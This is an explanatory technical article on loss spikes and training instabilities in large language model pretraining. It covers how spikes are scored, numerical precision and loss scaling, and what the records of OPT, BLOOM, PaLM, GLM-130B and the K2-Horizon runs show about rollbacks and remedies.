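# Loss spikes and instabilities in large language model pretraining: what the training records show and what loss monitoring detects

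## What is a loss spike, and what else could a jump in the loss mean?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It acquires most of its ability in pretraining, one long run in which an optimization algorithm adjusts billions of numerical weights in small steps to improve the predictions. Engineers follow the run mainly through the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. The loss falls quickly at first and then very slowly. A loss spike is a sharp rise of the training loss above its recent level. Many spikes vanish within a few steps, but after others the loss stays high, and the team has to return to a saved copy of the model and repeat part of the run.

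### One training step

Each step begins with a batch, a sample of text from the training data. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a batch holds 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, about 33.6 million tokens in all. At every position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

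p(i) = exp(a(i)) / Σ exp(a(j)), where a(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The training loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p over all positions in the batch, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.89 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 41% (the geometric mean over the batch). A model that spread its probability evenly over a 250,624-token vocabulary would have a loss of 12.4.

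The software then computes each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. The optimizer moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Most language-model runs use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of the recent size of that weight's gradients. The learning rate scales all the updates. In the K2 Team's largest run, which took 450,000 steps, the learning rate rose to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 4,500 steps, a phase called warmup, and then stayed there. The gradient norm is the length of the vector of all the weights' gradients. When it exceeds a limit (1.0 in this run), a safeguard called clipping scales the whole vector down.

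About every 250 steps, the system also saved a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which training can resume. A restart resumes from the latest checkpoint, while a rollback returns to an earlier one and discards the steps since then.

All of this arithmetic has limited precision. Numbers in the 32-bit format fp32 are accurate but slow to multiply, so most of the work happens in one of two common 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16. Fp16 has fine steps between numbers but cannot hold anything above 65,504. Bf16 reaches about 3 × 10³⁸ but has coarser steps, so around 100 it can represent only multiples of one half. The K2 Team kept the master copy of the weights in fp32, computed losses and gradients in bf16, and added up the gradients in fp32.

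### The shapes of a bad curve

Von Csefalvay's *The post-training instrument cluster*, which is about fine-tuning, lists training loss, validation loss and gradient norm as the three plots on a standard dashboard. Pretraining teams plot the same three. Validation loss is the same average as training loss, but computed on text the model is never trained on. Teams usually add throughput, the number of tokens processed per second. A drop in throughput points to a problem with the hardware or the network rather than the learning.

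In *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, Bekman and Foreman (2024) collect training-loss curves from several large runs and warn that their explanations are often educated guesses. Most of the spikes in an early 13-billion-parameter experiment for BLOOM, an open multilingual model, were harmless, and the loss recovered quickly even from the huge ones. The final BLOOM run, with 176 billion parameters, had one spike and recovered in 200 steps. IDEFICS-80B, a model for images and text, took longer to recover from one spike and did not fully recover from another. In a 104-billion-parameter trial run before BLOOM, the loss spiked, began to recover and then diverged, meaning that it rose and did not come back down without intervention.

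A training run can diverge without a spike. In several attempts to train the same 104-billion-parameter model, the loss drifted upward with no sudden jump. After each restart it improved a little, then climbed again. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports a slower case. Two 404-million-parameter models that differed in learning rate followed nearly the same loss curve for most of training. Then the one with the higher rate stopped improving, and its loss rose steadily to the end. The divergence was not visible on the plot until most of the computing budget had been used.

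How long a loss spike lasts seems to matter more than how high it rises. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark results close to random guessing. *LLM360 K2* (2025), on an earlier 65-billion-parameter model, calls these benign and malignant and offers a reason for the difference. Spikes usually come with very large gradient norms, so clipping shrinks those updates and the weights hardly change. In a spike of more than 100 steps, however, some gradients are small enough to stay under the clipping limit and are not reduced. The team had two major malignant spikes and rolled training back to before each one.

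The K2 Team's largest run contains an example of each. One spike lifted the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. In another, which began at step 84,114, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still above its old level at step 84,547, where that branch ends. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the rise did not recur. The discarded stretch works out to about 2,500 steps, or 85 billion tokens.

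Waiting does not always bring the loss back down. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) records "irreversible steps" in the training of a chemistry model, after which the run continues but the loss never recovers by itself. *BioMatrix* (2026) records milder spikes in the training of a model of biological sequences and text. Several disappeared within a few steps, with comparable validation loss before and after.

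### How to measure a spike

Whether a bump counts as a spike depends on how much the loss normally fluctuates. The K2 Team introduced a score for this in *K2-V2* (2025), on a 70-billion-parameter model, and used it again for K2-Horizon:

z = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The rolling median is the middle value of the loss over a trailing window of about 1% of the run. The median absolute deviation is the median of the distances between the loss and the rolling median at each step in the window. The factor 1.4826 converts this into a standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a bell curve. A step with z above 5 is a spike. In K2-Horizon, an episode runs from the first such step until z has stayed below 2 for three consecutive steps, so a jump that crosses the threshold several times before settling counts once.

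Take the single-step spike above. The rolling median was 0.89 and the loss reached 1.07. The published score of about 15 implies a median absolute deviation of about 0.008:

z = (1.07 − 0.89) / (1.4826 × 0.008) = 0.18 / 0.0119 ≈ 15

With these values, the score flags any loss above 0.95. This makes it sensitive: the very large batch keeps the usual fluctuation of the loss so small that a rise of 0.06 nats stands out. The score is used to count and compare spikes after they happen, while the automatic monitors that trigger rollbacks follow other rules.

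Other teams use different thresholds. In OLMo-core, the Allen Institute for AI's training library, *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor* flags a value more than 6 standard deviations above the mean of the previous 128, and applies the same rule to the gradient norm. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) sets the threshold at 3.2 running standard deviations above the running mean and requires several such deviations within ten steps, so it would exclude the single-step spike in the example above. *MXNorm* (2026) measures the total area of the curve above 3 standard deviations, so a long spike scores higher than a short one of equal height.

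Whether a rule uses the mean or the median also affects which jumps it counts. Suppose the loss sits at 0.89 and jumps to 5.0 for one step. For the next 128 steps, that one value raises the mean and standard deviation enough to lift the limit in OLMo-core to about 3.1, so a second jump, to 3.0, would not be counted. A median over thousands of steps would barely move. Spike counts from different reports are therefore comparable only if the reports use the same rule.

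### Jumps that are not failures

The training loss depends on the text in the batch as well as on the model. If the weights stay the same and the text gets harder to predict, the loss rises.

In the largest K2-Horizon run, the team changed the data mixture after 210,000 steps, discarded the optimizer's running averages and warmed the learning rate up again. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before the change and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it. This rise is larger than the one in the worked example, but it followed a planned change. The loss never returned to 0.88. It ended at 0.98, but on different text, so the two levels are not directly comparable, as the K2 Team notes.

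The order of the data can have a similar effect. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025), small models were trained on texts in a deliberate order instead of a random one, and their loss curves had many spikes. The model with the best benchmark results had more severe spikes than some of the models with the worst results. Across 84 models, more unstable curves were not significantly associated with worse results. With mixed data, even the average loss can mislead. Bekman and Foreman show that during the training of IDEFICS-80B, the loss sometimes spiked on one of its two datasets and not on the other.

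A planned change can also cause a brief but real instability. *COPUS* (2026), on a method that enlarges the batch during training, finds loss spikes when the batch size increases. The learning rate rises with the batch size, but Adam's running average of squared gradients still reflects the old batches, so the updates are too large for a few steps until the average adjusts to the new ones.

The loss can also jump down. While training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch with batches of only eight samples, Bekman saw the loss drop from 4 to 2.5 within about 60 steps after a long period of slow progress. A colleague called it "the grokking moment", after the term for sudden generalization late in training. We can't tell from the loss curve alone what, if anything, had formed inside the model.

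### Three meanings of "instability"

Engineers use "instability" for almost any misbehaviour of the curve. The word covers at least three different things, and they call for different evidence.

Numerical instability is failure caused by rounding, overflow or underflow that would not occur in exact arithmetic. Bekman and Foreman's *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (2024) gives an example from attention, the part of the network that lets the model draw on earlier tokens. Attention multiplies a query vector by a key vector and scales the result down. Scaling the two vectors before multiplying them is mathematically equivalent, but can give a different result in fp16. If both vectors have 128 entries of 25, their product is 80,000, which exceeds fp16's maximum of 65,504 and becomes infinity, and dividing it afterward still gives infinity. Scaling the vectors first gives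 7,071, which is within fp16's range.

Optimization instability is failure caused by updates too large for the local shape of the loss. It can occur even without rounding error. If the loss is a valley with curvature c, a plain gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηc. When c exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step lands higher on the opposite wall. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) works through a model with only two weights, whose loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. At a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, then recovers as the weights settle in a flatter part of the valley, where the curvature is 2.01, just under the 2/η limit of 2.11. In language models, *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) finds spikes and plateaus near the end of warmup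 when the warmup is extremely short, and attributes them to a learning rate too large for the steepest direction. Whether spikes in very large runs have the same cause is still an open question.

Repeating a run at higher precision is one way to tell numerical instability from optimization instability. When Chen and colleagues tried this with 28-million-parameter models, the runs failed if the final layer computed its logits in bf16 but stayed stable in fp32 across five random seeds. The optimizer's updates made the logits grow in fp32 too, but this growth caused failure only when combined with the rounding in bf16.

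Mechanistic change is the formation, loss or replacement of a computation inside the model. It need not be a fault. Suppose an article mentions "Ilse Brandvold" in its first line and "Ilse" again 300 tokens later. A model that has learned only general statistics might give the correct next token a probability of 1%. A model with an attention pattern that finds the earlier "Ilse" and copies what followed it might give that token 50%, which would reduce the loss at that position from 4.6 to 0.7. Researchers call the parts of the model that do this "induction heads".

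If such positions make up 1% of the batch and the copying mechanism breaks in a single step, the average loss rises by 0.039. With the fluctuations of the worked example, z is 3.3, below the alarm threshold of 5. If the damage lasts, the rolling median rises to the new level after about half a window, and the signal disappears. The score would also miss the formation of the mechanism, because that lowers the loss and the score flags only rises. These numbers are invented, and a mechanism used at 2% of the positions would trigger the alarm if it broke. But the alarm would not distinguish that break from an oversized update.

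Of the three possibilities (faults in the arithmetic, faults in the optimization, and changes in what the model computes), a loss alarm may miss the third. At one checkpoint of the K2 Team's 3.7-billion-parameter model, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was down by about 28 percentage points, and the score on the mathematics test GSM8K was down by about 15. Both had recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint, and the team found no corresponding loss spike. Without examining the model's internals, nobody can say whether a mechanism had failed or only the form of the answers had changed.

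## What do the records of OPT, BLOOM and PaLM say went wrong?

Four groups that trained language models of more than 100 billion parameters in 2021 and 2022 published accounts of unstable training: Meta for OPT-175B, the BigScience collaboration for BLOOM and a failed predecessor, Google for PaLM, and Tsinghua University for GLM-130B. The accounts are more useful on remedies than on causes, because the teams were trying to save an expensive run rather than conduct an experiment, and they often changed several things at once.

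### OPT-175B: broken machines and a diverging loss

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs between 5 November 2021 and 6 January 2022. It is the largest of the Open Pre-trained Transformers, a family of models that roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3 in size and performance. Meta released a 114-page logbook written by the engineers on call. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the run's problems and treats hardware failures separately from loss divergences.

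Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. For each manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. The system recovered from other failures automatically. Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were at least 70 of these automatic restarts, based on the difference between the number of machines replaced and the number of manual restarts. The estimate is rough because one restart may remove several machines or none. If it is right, the run was interrupted at least 105 times in 63 days, or about once every 14 hours.

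A hardware failure of this kind stops the job but leaves the saved weights intact, so it doesn't show whether the model was learning properly. People sometimes group hardware failures with learning problems. For example, sam.onl's (2026) slides on training at scale put OPT's restarts for broken machines in the same list of failures as the loss spikes of BLOOM and GLM-130B.

The run took 4.30 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. At its top speed of 147 trillion operations per second on each GPU, it would have finished in about 34 days, a little over half of the 63 days it took. The remaining time includes outages, tests and slower stretches. The totals do not show how much of it was due to loss divergences.

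In a divergence, the model got worse even though the machines were working. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many divergences occurred, but they noticed that the norm of the final layer's activations (the length of the vector of numbers that layer produces) tended to spike at the same time, and the "loss scalar" tended to crash to 0.

### Dynamic loss scaling

The loss scalar works around fp16's limited ability to represent very small numbers. Meta kept OPT's weights in fp16, which has a low maximum of 65,504 and a smallest positive value of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Anything below half of that rounds to zero. A weight whose gradient rounds to zero gets no signal from that batch.

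To avoid this, the software multiplies the loss by a factor S before computing the gradients, which makes every gradient S times larger. It then divides the gradients by S at higher precision before the update. For example, fp16 would round a gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁸ to zero, but with S = 1,024 the gradient becomes about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which fp16 can hold.

If S is too large, the biggest gradients overflow instead. At S = 1,024, any gradient above about 64 exceeds the fp16 maximum when scaled and becomes infinite. Dynamic loss scaling therefore adjusts S during the run. The software usually checks the gradients for infinities at every step. If it finds one, it skips the update and halves S. After a long stretch without overflow, it doubles S. In a healthy run, S stays near the highest value that doesn't cause overflow.

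Zhang and colleagues report only a correlation between the growing activations and the falling scalar S, but the arithmetic suggests why the two are linked. A weight's gradient is its input activation multiplied by the error signal that comes back. If the activations double and nothing else changes, the gradients double too, and S has to halve. Growing activations can also cause a worse problem, because they have to fit into fp16 themselves. An activation that passes 65,504 becomes infinite before the software computes the loss. Changing S can't fix this, because S enters the calculation only after that.

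From then on, the software may find an infinity at every step. Each time, it halves S and skips the update, so the weights don't change and the next batch is likely to overflow too. Starting from 65,536, S reaches 1 after 16 such steps and drops below 0.00001 after another 17.

A scalar below 1 also shrinks small gradients, which the scalar is meant to enlarge. At S = 1/128, a gradient of 10⁻⁶, which fp16 can represent without scaling, shrinks to about 8 × 10⁻⁹ and rounds to zero. So a low scalar is at first a symptom, but it can then cause problems itself. This may be why resetting it, one of the remedies Meta tried, rescued the run from some divergences but not from others. A reset would help if S had stayed low after a brief overflow, but not if the activations were still growing.

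Meta also guarded against fp16's narrow range by splitting the division in gradient averaging into two steps, but OPT's loss still diverged. In a large run, many groups of GPUs compute gradients on their own share of the batch, and the system averages the results. With 100 groups, adding the gradients before dividing by 100 risks overflow, while dividing by 100 first risks rounding small gradients to zero. OPT's software would instead divide by 10, add the gradients, and divide by 10 again.

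### From the alarm to the restart

Meta's main response to a divergence was to go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate. The most recent checkpoint might already contain the problem, because the activations can grow for a while before the loss rises. The team therefore looked for a checkpoint where the loss scalar was still at least 1.0 and after which the activation norm would fall instead of growing without limit.

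That rule might work like this, with invented numbers. The loss starts to climb at step 41,000, and the team has a checkpoint for every 250 steps. The scalar fell below 1 at step 40,900, so the team can't use the checkpoint at 41,000. The scalar was still 64 at step 40,750, so they resume from there at a lower learning rate. The loss looks normal, but the activation norm keeps rising, so they stop and try again from 40,250. This time the norm falls over the next few hundred steps, and they let the run continue. The team has now discarded the 750 steps that originally followed step 40,250, as well as the failed attempt from 40,750.

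The scalar at a checkpoint is recorded, but to find out whether the activations will shrink under a new learning rate, engineers have to resume training and watch. In this example, the loss alone would have misled the engineers, because it looked fine after the first attempt.

### What else Meta changed

The original plan for OPT was to raise the learning rate for 2,000 steps and then lower it steadily to 10% of its peak over 300 billion tokens. Engineers made several changes to this schedule during the run, and the effects are clearly visible in the validation perplexity, which is the exponential of the validation loss. OPT's loss curve therefore partly reflects its engineers' decisions.

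OPT-175B's training may have been unstable because its updates were too large. In Meta's list of settings, the peak learning rate falls from 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the 125-million-parameter model to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the 66-billion-parameter model, then rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for OPT-175B, although the two largest models use the same batch size of 2 million tokens. This explanation is only a guess, because Zhang and colleagues do not report a second 175-billion-parameter run with a lower rate from the start.

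Early in training, the team also found that lowering the gradient clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3 made the run more stable. A lower limit helps because it shrinks unusually large gradients more than ordinary ones. If the gradient norm is normally 0.2 and one batch produces a norm of 5, a limit of 1.0 reduces that gradient to 5 times the normal size, while a limit of 0.3 reduces it to 1.5 times the normal size. Shrinking all gradients by the same factor would make almost no difference once Adam's averages had adjusted, because Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.

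The engineers also tried replacing AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses the same learning rate for every weight, but progress quickly stalled and they switched back. Moving to a newer version of Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training across many GPUs, made the run faster and reduced the pressure on the activation norms. This suggests that some of the trouble came from how the software carried out the calculation, though Zhang and colleagues do not identify which part of the code was responsible.

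The team had also tried to prevent instability before the run. It left out some parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text, because they tended to cause spikes in the gradient norm of 1.3-billion-parameter models, and it left out others for different reasons. This screening did not keep the 175-billion-parameter model stable. The abstract of a talk on OPT-175B at @Scale, an engineering conference series, lists "limitations of transferring results from small-scale experiments" among its topics.

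The same abstract mentions "numerical instabilities" midway through training. The collapse of the loss scalar supports that label, since it happens when numbers no longer fit into fp16. The remedy fits the label less well, because a lower learning rate does not make fp16 more accurate. Both kinds of instability may have contributed, since oversized updates could have made the activations grow until they no longer fit into fp16. A lower learning rate would help in either case, so we cannot infer from its success which instability came first. Repeating the failing stretch at higher precision and changing nothing else, as Chen and colleagues did with small models, would have been a better test.

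### BigScience's 104-billion-parameter model

*BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) describes BigScience as an open research collaboration with more than 1,200 registered participants. The collaboration trained its models on a French public supercomputer. Before BLOOM, its engineers spent several months on a model with 104 billion parameters. Hugging Face, whose engineers led the work, calls that effort a complete failure in *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*.

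The starting weights caused the first problem. Before training, the software fills the network with random numbers from a bell curve, and Megatron's default standard deviation for that curve was 0.02. Bekman and Foreman write in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* that the runs could not get past the first few thousand steps until the team realized this was far too large. A better value depends on the width of the model, N, which is the number of entries in the vector that represents each token:

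σ = √(2 / (5N))

For the 104-billion-parameter model, N was 11,600, which gives 0.0059. The engineers used 0.006.

The width, N, matters because each output of a weight matrix is a sum of N products. If the inputs are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the outputs have a standard deviation of σ√N, which is 2.15 for σ = 0.02 and 0.65 for σ = 0.006. The difference grows in attention because the model multiplies queries by keys, and both are outputs of such matrices. After the usual scaling, the attention logits have a standard deviation of about 4.6 for σ = 0.02 and 0.4 for σ = 0.006.

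The softmax then exponentiates these logits. With σ = 0.02, an earlier token whose logit is one standard deviation above average gets about 100 times the weight of an average token, compared with 1.5 times with σ = 0.006. So with the default setting, the untrained model would start by concentrating its attention on a few arbitrary tokens.

For BLOOM, which had a width of 14,336, the team chose an even smaller value, √(1/(3N)) = 0.0048. The formula came from a 530-billion-parameter model that the developers of Megatron and DeepSpeed, another training library, had built together. Bekman considers this choice a crucial reason for BLOOM's stability, though surely not the only one. OPT's loss diverged even though Meta used 0.006 at a width of 12,288, close to what the first formula gives.

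With smaller starting weights, BigScience's runs lasted longer but still failed. In experiment 11, the engineers lowered the learning rate from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. This helped, but at about step 11,500 the loss spiked hugely and took some 2,000 steps to recover. The team then put the experiment on hold to try other approaches. The timestamps in the file names of BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* show that the first six files for experiment 11 were created between 18 and 22 October 2021. The logging software starts a new file with every launch, whatever ended the previous run, so the six files don't necessarily represent six failures.

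The 104-billion-parameter model usually did not recover from a spike. The engineers then rolled back to the last checkpoint before the instability and skipped the data from that stretch, in one example 400 steps' worth. They also tried a longer warmup, a different ratio of width to depth, and a curriculum that changed the training examples over time. In Adam, they lowered β2, the decay rate for the running average of squared gradients, from 0.999 to 0.95. This shortened the averaging window from about 1,000 steps to about 20. OPT also used 0.95, so this setting did not guarantee stability either.

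One remedy was to change the random seed, which usually just moved the failure to another point in training. This doesn't settle whether bad data was the cause, because a new seed changes the order in which the model sees the text. The failure may have moved because the bad text moved, or because the model was already close to instability and a different batch set it off. Telling these apart would require checking whether the same text preceded the failure each time.

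### Why BLOOM went better

BLOOM's training started on 11 March 2022, with live training curves available online (BigScience, 2022), and took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs. The final training loss was 1.939 after 95,000 steps (Muennighoff, *Update training statistics*). The loss spiked once and recovered in 200 steps, about 0.2% of the run.

The slides by sam.onl list "frequent loss spikes" under BLOOM-176B, which contradicts Bekman's account. His is more credible because he worked on the run and refers readers to the public curve. The slides may have mixed up BLOOM with the experiments that preceded it.

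In *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, Bekman and Foreman name fp16 and "data that had a lot of garbage in it" as the two main obstacles for the 104-billion-parameter model. They write that switching to bf16, using much cleaner data and adding a normalization step after the embedding layer "made all the difference" for BLOOM.

Activations and gradients that overflow fp16 fit easily within bf16's range, so a bf16 run does not need a loss scalar, and the form of collapse that Meta saw in OPT could not happen in the same way. Hugging Face believes that switching to bf16 turned "a potential nightmare into a relatively smooth process", and adds that the teams behind the 530-billion-parameter model had also advised against fp16.

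The coarse steps of bf16 create a different risk, that small gradients are lost when added to a much larger total. BLOOM's system split each batch into small pieces and added up their gradients one after another. If the running total is 100 and the next piece contributes 0.2, the result rounds back to 100, because the next number bf16 can hold is 100.5. After forty such contributions, the total would still be 100 instead of 108. To prevent this, Olatunji Ruwase, one of the project's outside engineers, wrote a new optimizer that does the addition in fp32. BigScience used bf16 for most calculations and fp32 where small errors would accumulate, including in the master copy of the weights.

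Normalizing the embeddings changes the model itself by adding a step, layer normalization, after the embedding layer. The embedding layer is a table that turns each token into a vector for the following layers to use. Layer normalization subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift, so the first layer after it gets inputs of a steady size even if the vectors in the table grow or shrink during training.

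BigScience's engineers got the idea from bitsandbytes, a software library that includes an embedding layer with this normalization. In their trials, it helped a great deal with the spikes from which a run could not recover. The normalization has its own learned weights, so a team has to include it from the first training step and can't add it later in an emergency. It also limits what the model can express, because it removes information that the length of a token's vector could carry. If two tokens' vectors point in the same direction but one is twice as long, they are practically identical after normalization.

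These runs don't show which of the three changes mattered most. Each change can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. The 104-billion-parameter runs and BLOOM cover the cases with none of the changes and all three, and the trials of embedding normalization in fp16 cover a little of what lies between. They don't show whether BLOOM still needed the normalization once it used bf16. The two models also differed in size, width and starting weights. BLOOM took about a million GPU-hours, so training it eight times was not feasible. Shorter tests might have been enough, since the 104-billion-parameter model tended to diverge early, but they could not have shown what happens late in a run.

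OPT used fp16 and diverged repeatedly, even though its data was partly screened and its starting weights were small. This is consistent with fp16 being the cause. But the K2 Team's largest run used bf16 and still needed a rollback after a spike, so bf16 removes only one of the ways a run can fail.

### PaLM and GLM-130B

PaLM is a family of Google models from 2022, the largest of which has 540 billion parameters. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* reports that Google saw "dozens" of loss spikes at "highly irregular intervals" when training the larger models. The team could not find the root cause. It restarted from a checkpoint before the spike and skipped the batches that might have been responsible. Because "dozens" is a loose, secondhand count, it is not a good basis for comparing PaLM's spike rate with that of other runs.

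This remedy combines going back to an earlier checkpoint with skipping the suspicious batches. Skipping them after the spike without going back would be too late, because the weights and the optimizer's running averages would already have changed. Going back without skipping anything might not help either, because if the hardware repeats its calculations exactly, the same weights, optimizer state and batches will produce the same spike. Something has to be different in the second run, such as the learning rate, which Meta changed, or the data, which Google changed.

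Lowering the learning rate affects every later step, as OPT's validation curve shows. Skipping batches keeps the planned schedule, but it loses some text and takes computing time to repeat steps. It suits a run with isolated spikes. If the activations have been growing for thousands of steps, skipping some text seems unlikely to stop the growth.

The spike could disappear after a rollback even if the skipped text was not bad, because the new batches take the weights along a slightly different path. Any other change of path might have worked as well. Bekman and Foreman classify PaLM's spikes as the result of a "bad" combination of a data batch and the model's parameter state. On this view, the same text might be harmless a few thousand steps earlier or later.

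GLM-130B, a model for English and Chinese, ran into trouble at about the same time. The research group Tsinghua KEG first tried to train it in January 2022, according to *GLM-130B*, the group's history of the project. The group chose 130 billion parameters so that the finished model would run on a single server with eight 40-gigabyte GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 260 of the server's 320 gigabytes of GPU memory.

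According to slides on sam.onl, GLM-130B's loss spikes became "increasingly frequent", and the run recovered from only some of them. If so, the pattern differs from PaLM's, which was irregular. Bad text should turn up at a fairly constant rate in well-shuffled data, so spikes that become more frequent would suggest that the model was becoming more sensitive. But the evidence for this pattern is one line in a list that is probably wrong about BLOOM.

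### Did anyone look inside the model?

Meta's engineers came closest to monitoring the model's internal computation, because they tracked the norm of the final layer's activations as well as the training loss, validation perplexity and gradient norm. The activation norm helped them choose restart points, but a norm measures only a vector's size. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) point in different directions but both have length 5. A layer could therefore stop copying names from earlier in the text and start doing something else without changing the norm of its output. The loss scalar is even less directly related to the model's computation, since it depends on whether numbers fit into fp16.

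BigScience published more material, including intermediate checkpoints of BLOOM. The weights take up 329 gigabytes, and a complete checkpoint with the optimizer's state takes up 2.3 terabytes, so saving one at every step is impractical. To learn what BLOOM's spike did to the model, a researcher would want one checkpoint from just before the spike, at least one from the 200 steps of recovery, and one from afterwards. To study a rollback, the researcher would also need weights from the discarded part of the run, which a team has little reason to keep.

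In their accounts of OPT and the 104-billion-parameter trials, the engineers judged a recovery by whether the loss came down, the activations stopped growing, and training continued. They do not describe comparing attention patterns or any other internal computation before and after a spike. They may not have needed to, since a team that has to decide within hours whether to roll back wants to know if the run will survive.

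*Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, from Ai2's later open project, uses saved checkpoints to examine the training of OLMo 7B 0724, a 7-billion-parameter model. The embedding vectors had shrunk during training, and "outlier features", individual entries much larger than the rest, had appeared in the early layers. Ai2 suggests that both might have destabilized the run. The shrinkage gives some support to BigScience's embedding normalization, which keeps the first layer's inputs at a steady size even when the embeddings shrink.

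Ai2 also cites earlier research showing that a model's weights can keep growing throughout pretraining, so growth by itself is not a sign of failure. This analysis looks further into the model than Meta's did, but it too measures the size of internal quantities. It does not establish which computations the model carries out with them, or whether any of those computations changed when the loss spiked.

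## How often do the large runs of 2025 and 2026 still spike?

Large runs still spike, some of them hundreds of times. *K2-Horizon* has the most complete count because the K2 Team scored every logged step of its pretraining runs, including steps it later discarded. Reports on other models from 2025 and 2026 range from a single spike to repeated instability with no count given. They differ partly because some runs were more stable than others and partly because teams count spikes differently.

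### Six models under one counting rule

Four of the six K2-Horizon models are dense, meaning they use every weight to process every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers replace one large block of weights with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few experts for each token. The largest model, the flagship, has the full name 375B-A23B because it has about 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them per token.

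When a team resumes a run from an earlier checkpoint, it discards the steps it had trained after that checkpoint. Those discarded steps are an erased branch, and the steps that led to the final model are the accepted trajectory. The K2 Team searched both for steps with a z-score above 5. It calculated all the scores using the median and usual fluctuation of the accepted trajectory, so a jump of a given height at a given step gets the same score in either.

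| Model | Learning rate after warmup | Steps | Episodes, accepted | Episodes, erased | Share in first 40% of steps | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | falls to 10% of peak | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | constant | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | constant | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | constant | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
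| 36B-A4B | constant | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B-A23B, phase 1 | constant | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B-A23B, phase 2 | constant | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

The flagship has two rows because the team changed its data mixture partway through and restarted the step counter. In phase 1, 69% of the spike episodes happened on branches that the team later erased, compared with 35% in phase 2. Of the 376 episodes across both phases, 154 occurred in the final model's training history, about one every 2,900 steps.

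Most of these were short, and half of the phase 1 episodes on the accepted trajectory lasted four steps or fewer. Their peak z-scores had a median of about 17 and a maximum of about 950. If the usual fluctuation was the same as in the earlier worked example, a score of 17 would be a rise of 0.2 nats and a score of 950 a rise of about 11 nats. After a rise of 11 nats, the model would predict no better than one that guesses evenly over its whole vocabulary.

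The usual response to a spike was to restart from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. In 40 cases the run went back further, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a spike episode. The deepest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens. Since each rollback discarded more than 250 steps, the 40 together discarded at least 10,000 steps, a little over 2% of the run, and probably well more than that.

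Larger models did not consistently spike more. The 7B model had 509 episodes and 43 rollbacks, more than the flagship, and its deepest rollback discarded about 441 billion tokens. The 32B model had 105 episodes, although it was trained on the same batches in the same order as the 7B model. The 7B model's learning rate was twice as high, which may explain some of the gap.

Learning rate can't explain why the 3.7B model had 226 episodes and the 36B-A4B model had 33. Both used the same batches, peak learning rate and layer width. The 36B-A4B model is a mixture-of-experts model, but it also has more layers and a modified form of attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. Still, it is evidence against any simple rule that mixture-of-experts models are less stable.

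The K2 Team also introduced a normalization step that limits extreme values inside the network, which it says made training more stable at many model sizes. The flagship and the 0.9B model did not use it. Its absence might help explain the flagship's instability, but the 7B model used it and was still unstable.

The runs rank differently by rollbacks than by spike episodes. The K2 Team judges stability by rollbacks and calls four of the runs stable because they had at most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps. The 7B run had 3.9 per 100,000 steps, and the flagship had 13.8 in phase 1 and 4.6 in phase 2. The 3.7B run had the lowest rollback rate, with one in 1.1 million steps, but it had more than twice as many spike episodes as the 32B run.

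The comparison also depends on the unit. The flagship's accepted trajectory had about 40 episodes per 100,000 steps in phase 1, compared with 11 for the 0.9B model. But each flagship step covers four times as many tokens, so the rates per trillion tokens are nearly equal, at 12 for the flagship and 13 for the 0.9B model.

### Does a constant learning rate spread the spikes out?

*K2-V2* reports that the vast majority of the spikes in the K2 Team's earlier 70-billion-parameter model fell in the first 40% of training, and that they were especially frequent in the first 20%. In the K2-Horizon 32B model, which has the most similar design, only 52% of the spikes fell in the first 40%.

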